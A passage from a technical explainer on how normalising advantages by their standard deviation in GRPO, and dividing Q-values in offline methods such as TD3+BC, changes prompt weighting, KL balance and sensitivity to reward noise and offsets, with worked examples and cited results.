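The division also changes how much each prompt counts within one update. In a group of G answers with success rate p, the sizes of the raw advantages add up to 2G p(1 − p). After division they add up to 2G √(p(1 − p)), an identity Liu and colleagues take from earlier work. With eight answers per group, the total for a group with four correct answers is 2.3 times the total for a group with one correct answer before division, and 1.5 times afterwards. Adam can't undo this difference because it receives only the combined gradient of all the prompts.

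Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with and without the division on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The KL coefficient was zero, so βσ had no effect. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over 16 answers per question.

| Task | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Physics | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| Biology | 58.9 | 53.2 |
| Materials science | 69.8 | 73.3 |
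| Using software tools | 67.3 | 63.5 |
| Average | 65.8 | 64.6 |

They take the result as support for division. But the averages differ by only 1.2 points, results were better without it on two of the five tasks, and the test sets contain 50 to 210 questions. When they took the majority vote of the 16 answers instead, the averages were 67.3 and 67.1.

Their other evidence comes from a different training method, in which the model learns from its own predictions after seeing feedback such as a correct solution. This method has no reward advantages, so they weighted each question by hand. Weights of √(p(1 − p)), the pattern that dividing advantages by their spread produces in GRPO, gave an average accuracy of 74.8%. Weights of p(1 − p), the pattern that raw rewards produce, gave 71.3%, and equal weights gave 71.6%. These results favour the √(p(1 − p)) weights, although they may not carry over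 to GRPO.

### When the division changes the solution

In the gradient formula, σ is a fixed number for each prompt. In practice, the program estimates σ from the same few answers whose advantages it divides, and this estimate can change which behaviour training favours.

Suppose a safe action always earns 1, and a risky action earns 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The risky action is better on average, at 1.2. With groups of two, the normalised advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the two rewards differ. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that only the sign of the difference remains. The safe action beats the risky one 60% of the time, so training moves towards the safe action.

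With groups of four, the average update still favours the safe action if the policy starts with equal probabilities. A lucky reward of 3 raises the standard deviation of its group, which shrinks its own advantage. A group with only zeros and ones has a small standard deviation, so the zeros get large negative advantages. In very large groups, the standard deviation hardly varies between groups, and the update favours the risky action again.

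This reversal can't happen when a reliable check gives rewards of exactly 0 or 1, because the average push towards correct answers in a group then equals σ, which is never negative. The bias matters for rewards that take many values or depend on chance, such as a reward model's scores or a trading agent's profits.

Division can also cancel weights that a designer put there on purpose. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study how to train a model to solve a problem at least once in k attempts. With a KL penalty, they prove, the best policy for this goal is the same as for the ordinary goal with each prompt's rewards multiplied by

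k (1 − p*)^(k−1)

where p* is the success rate of the best policy. The multiplier is large for hard prompts and small for easy ones, since extra attempts add little when the first usually succeeds.

With k = 4 and β = 1, a prompt with a starting success rate of 0.5 gets a reward multiplier of 0.31, and one with a rate of 0.05 gets 1.78. The optimal policy then solves the first prompt 58% of the time and the second 24%, compared with 73% and 13% under the ordinary objective. If the program divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation σ before adding the KL penalty, both multipliers cancel, because each one scales σ as much as it scales the rewards.

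Division replaces the lost weights with different ones. It strengthens the reward relative to the penalty on prompts that the model almost always fails, as Matrenok and colleagues' goal requires, but it does the same on prompts that the model almost always solves. At a success rate of 0.95, it multiplies the rewards by 4.6, while the correct multiplier for k = 4 and β = 1 is about 0.0005. A program could apply the multipliers after the division, but each prompt's coefficient would still contain σ. Leaving out the division gives the intended policy directly.

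Even the subtraction of the mean can change a weight when the reward of one answer depends on the others. Gao and colleagues consider a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. An unusual answer raises the other answers' bonuses as well as its own, and subtracting the group's mean penalises it for doing so. The bonus keeps only a fraction

(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

of its intended weight, which is 3/7 for groups of eight, 1/3 for groups of four and zero for groups of two. A designer can compensate by tripling the bonus for groups of four, but no multiplier helps with groups of two. This fraction applies to simple bonuses that depend on pairs of answers and have the same value for both members of a pair. Dividing by the standard deviation afterwards doesn't recover the lost weight.

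Some researchers therefore leave the division out. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, only subtracts the group's mean. Lin and colleagues describe it as an attempt to reduce biases related to answer length and question difficulty. Gao and colleagues followed Dr. GRPO in their main experiments, as did Ackermann and colleagues in the version of GRPO they used to test reference resets. Without the division, β has the same meaning for every prompt, but the designer again has to match it to the size of the rewards.

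### When nearly all answers score alike

The squares of the normalised advantages in a group of G answers add up to G when ε is negligible. The program therefore updates the policy about as strongly when the answers are almost equally good as when they differ greatly.

Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 0.699, 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702. Their standard deviation is 0.0011, and the normalised advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 699, 700, 701 and 702 would give the same advantages. If the reward model's errors are around 0.01, the ranking is mostly noise, but the policy still takes a full step based on it. A KL penalty added after normalisation does little to prevent this, because its effective coefficient on the original reward scale is only 0.0011β.

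The same can happen in PPO before an agent has found any reward. All the advantages in a batch then come from the random outputs of an untrained critic, and dividing by their spread raises them from a typical size of perhaps 0.01 to about 1. In GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, groups with no correct answers avoid this problem because their advantages are exactly zero. If one answer in a group of G is correct, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 2.6 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64. Such a large advantage may be useful if the answer is correct for good reasons, but a lucky guess gets the same advantage.

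Lin and colleagues describe the opposite problem for such rewards. When a model almost always solves or fails a question, the rewards in most groups have no spread and the gradient from the reward vanishes, which wastes the time spent generating those answers. Which problem dominates depends on whether the rewards are exactly equal or only nearly so.

A larger ε would limit the noise. With ε = 0.1, the advantages in the reward-model example shrink to about 1% of their normalised size, while those in a group with a standard deviation of 0.5 keep 83% of theirs. But ε is in reward units, so the update would again depend on the scale of the rewards. DreamerV3 has the same compromise, since it divides returns by their range only if that range is larger than 1.

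### Dividing Q-values in offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. Its Q-values are unreliable for actions missing from the data, so many methods add a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. This imitation penalty works much like the KL penalty in training from human feedback, and it too must be weighed against reward.

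TD3+BC, a method from 2021, divides the Q-values by their mean absolute size before adding the penalty. In the form that maximises the objective, with κ as the weight of the imitation loss, the policy maximises

average Q / average |Q| − κ · (imitation loss)

The division treats average |Q| as a constant, so in the original units the imitation loss has a weight of κ times average |Q|. Like βσ, this weight grows in proportion to the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the balance unchanged.

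Adding a constant to every reward changes the balance between the Q-values and the imitation penalty when the Q-values are divided by their average size, because average |Q| measures their distance from zero rather than their spread. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions with Q-values of 2 and 1, so the average size is 1.5. In an endless task with γ = 0.9, adding 10 to every reward raises both values by 100 and the average size to 101.5. The gap between the actions is still 1, but after the division it has only 1/68 of its earlier weight against the imitation penalty, and the agent does little more than copy the data.

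Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, divide by the average absolute advantage, |Q − V|, instead. In a task that never ends, an offset raises Q and V by the same amount, so it cancels. They state as a theorem that, in such tasks, dividing by this average makes the policy's update independent of both scale and offset, while dividing by average |Q| does so only if the offset is zero. Their update is also unaffected by any shift that changes Q and V equally in a state, including the shift from potential-based shaping.

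To test this, they trained policies from the same critic with both kinds of division. With a single imitation weight for all environments, the best average success rate was 29.5% for the |Q| divisor and 49.3% for the advantage divisor. Because the critic was the same, the difference comes from how each division weighted the critic's values against imitation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offsets, since the two divisors also differ in size from task to task for other reasons.

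If the policy's actions in a batch are all about as good as the value estimates predict, the average advantage is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies the critic's errors relative to the imitation penalty.
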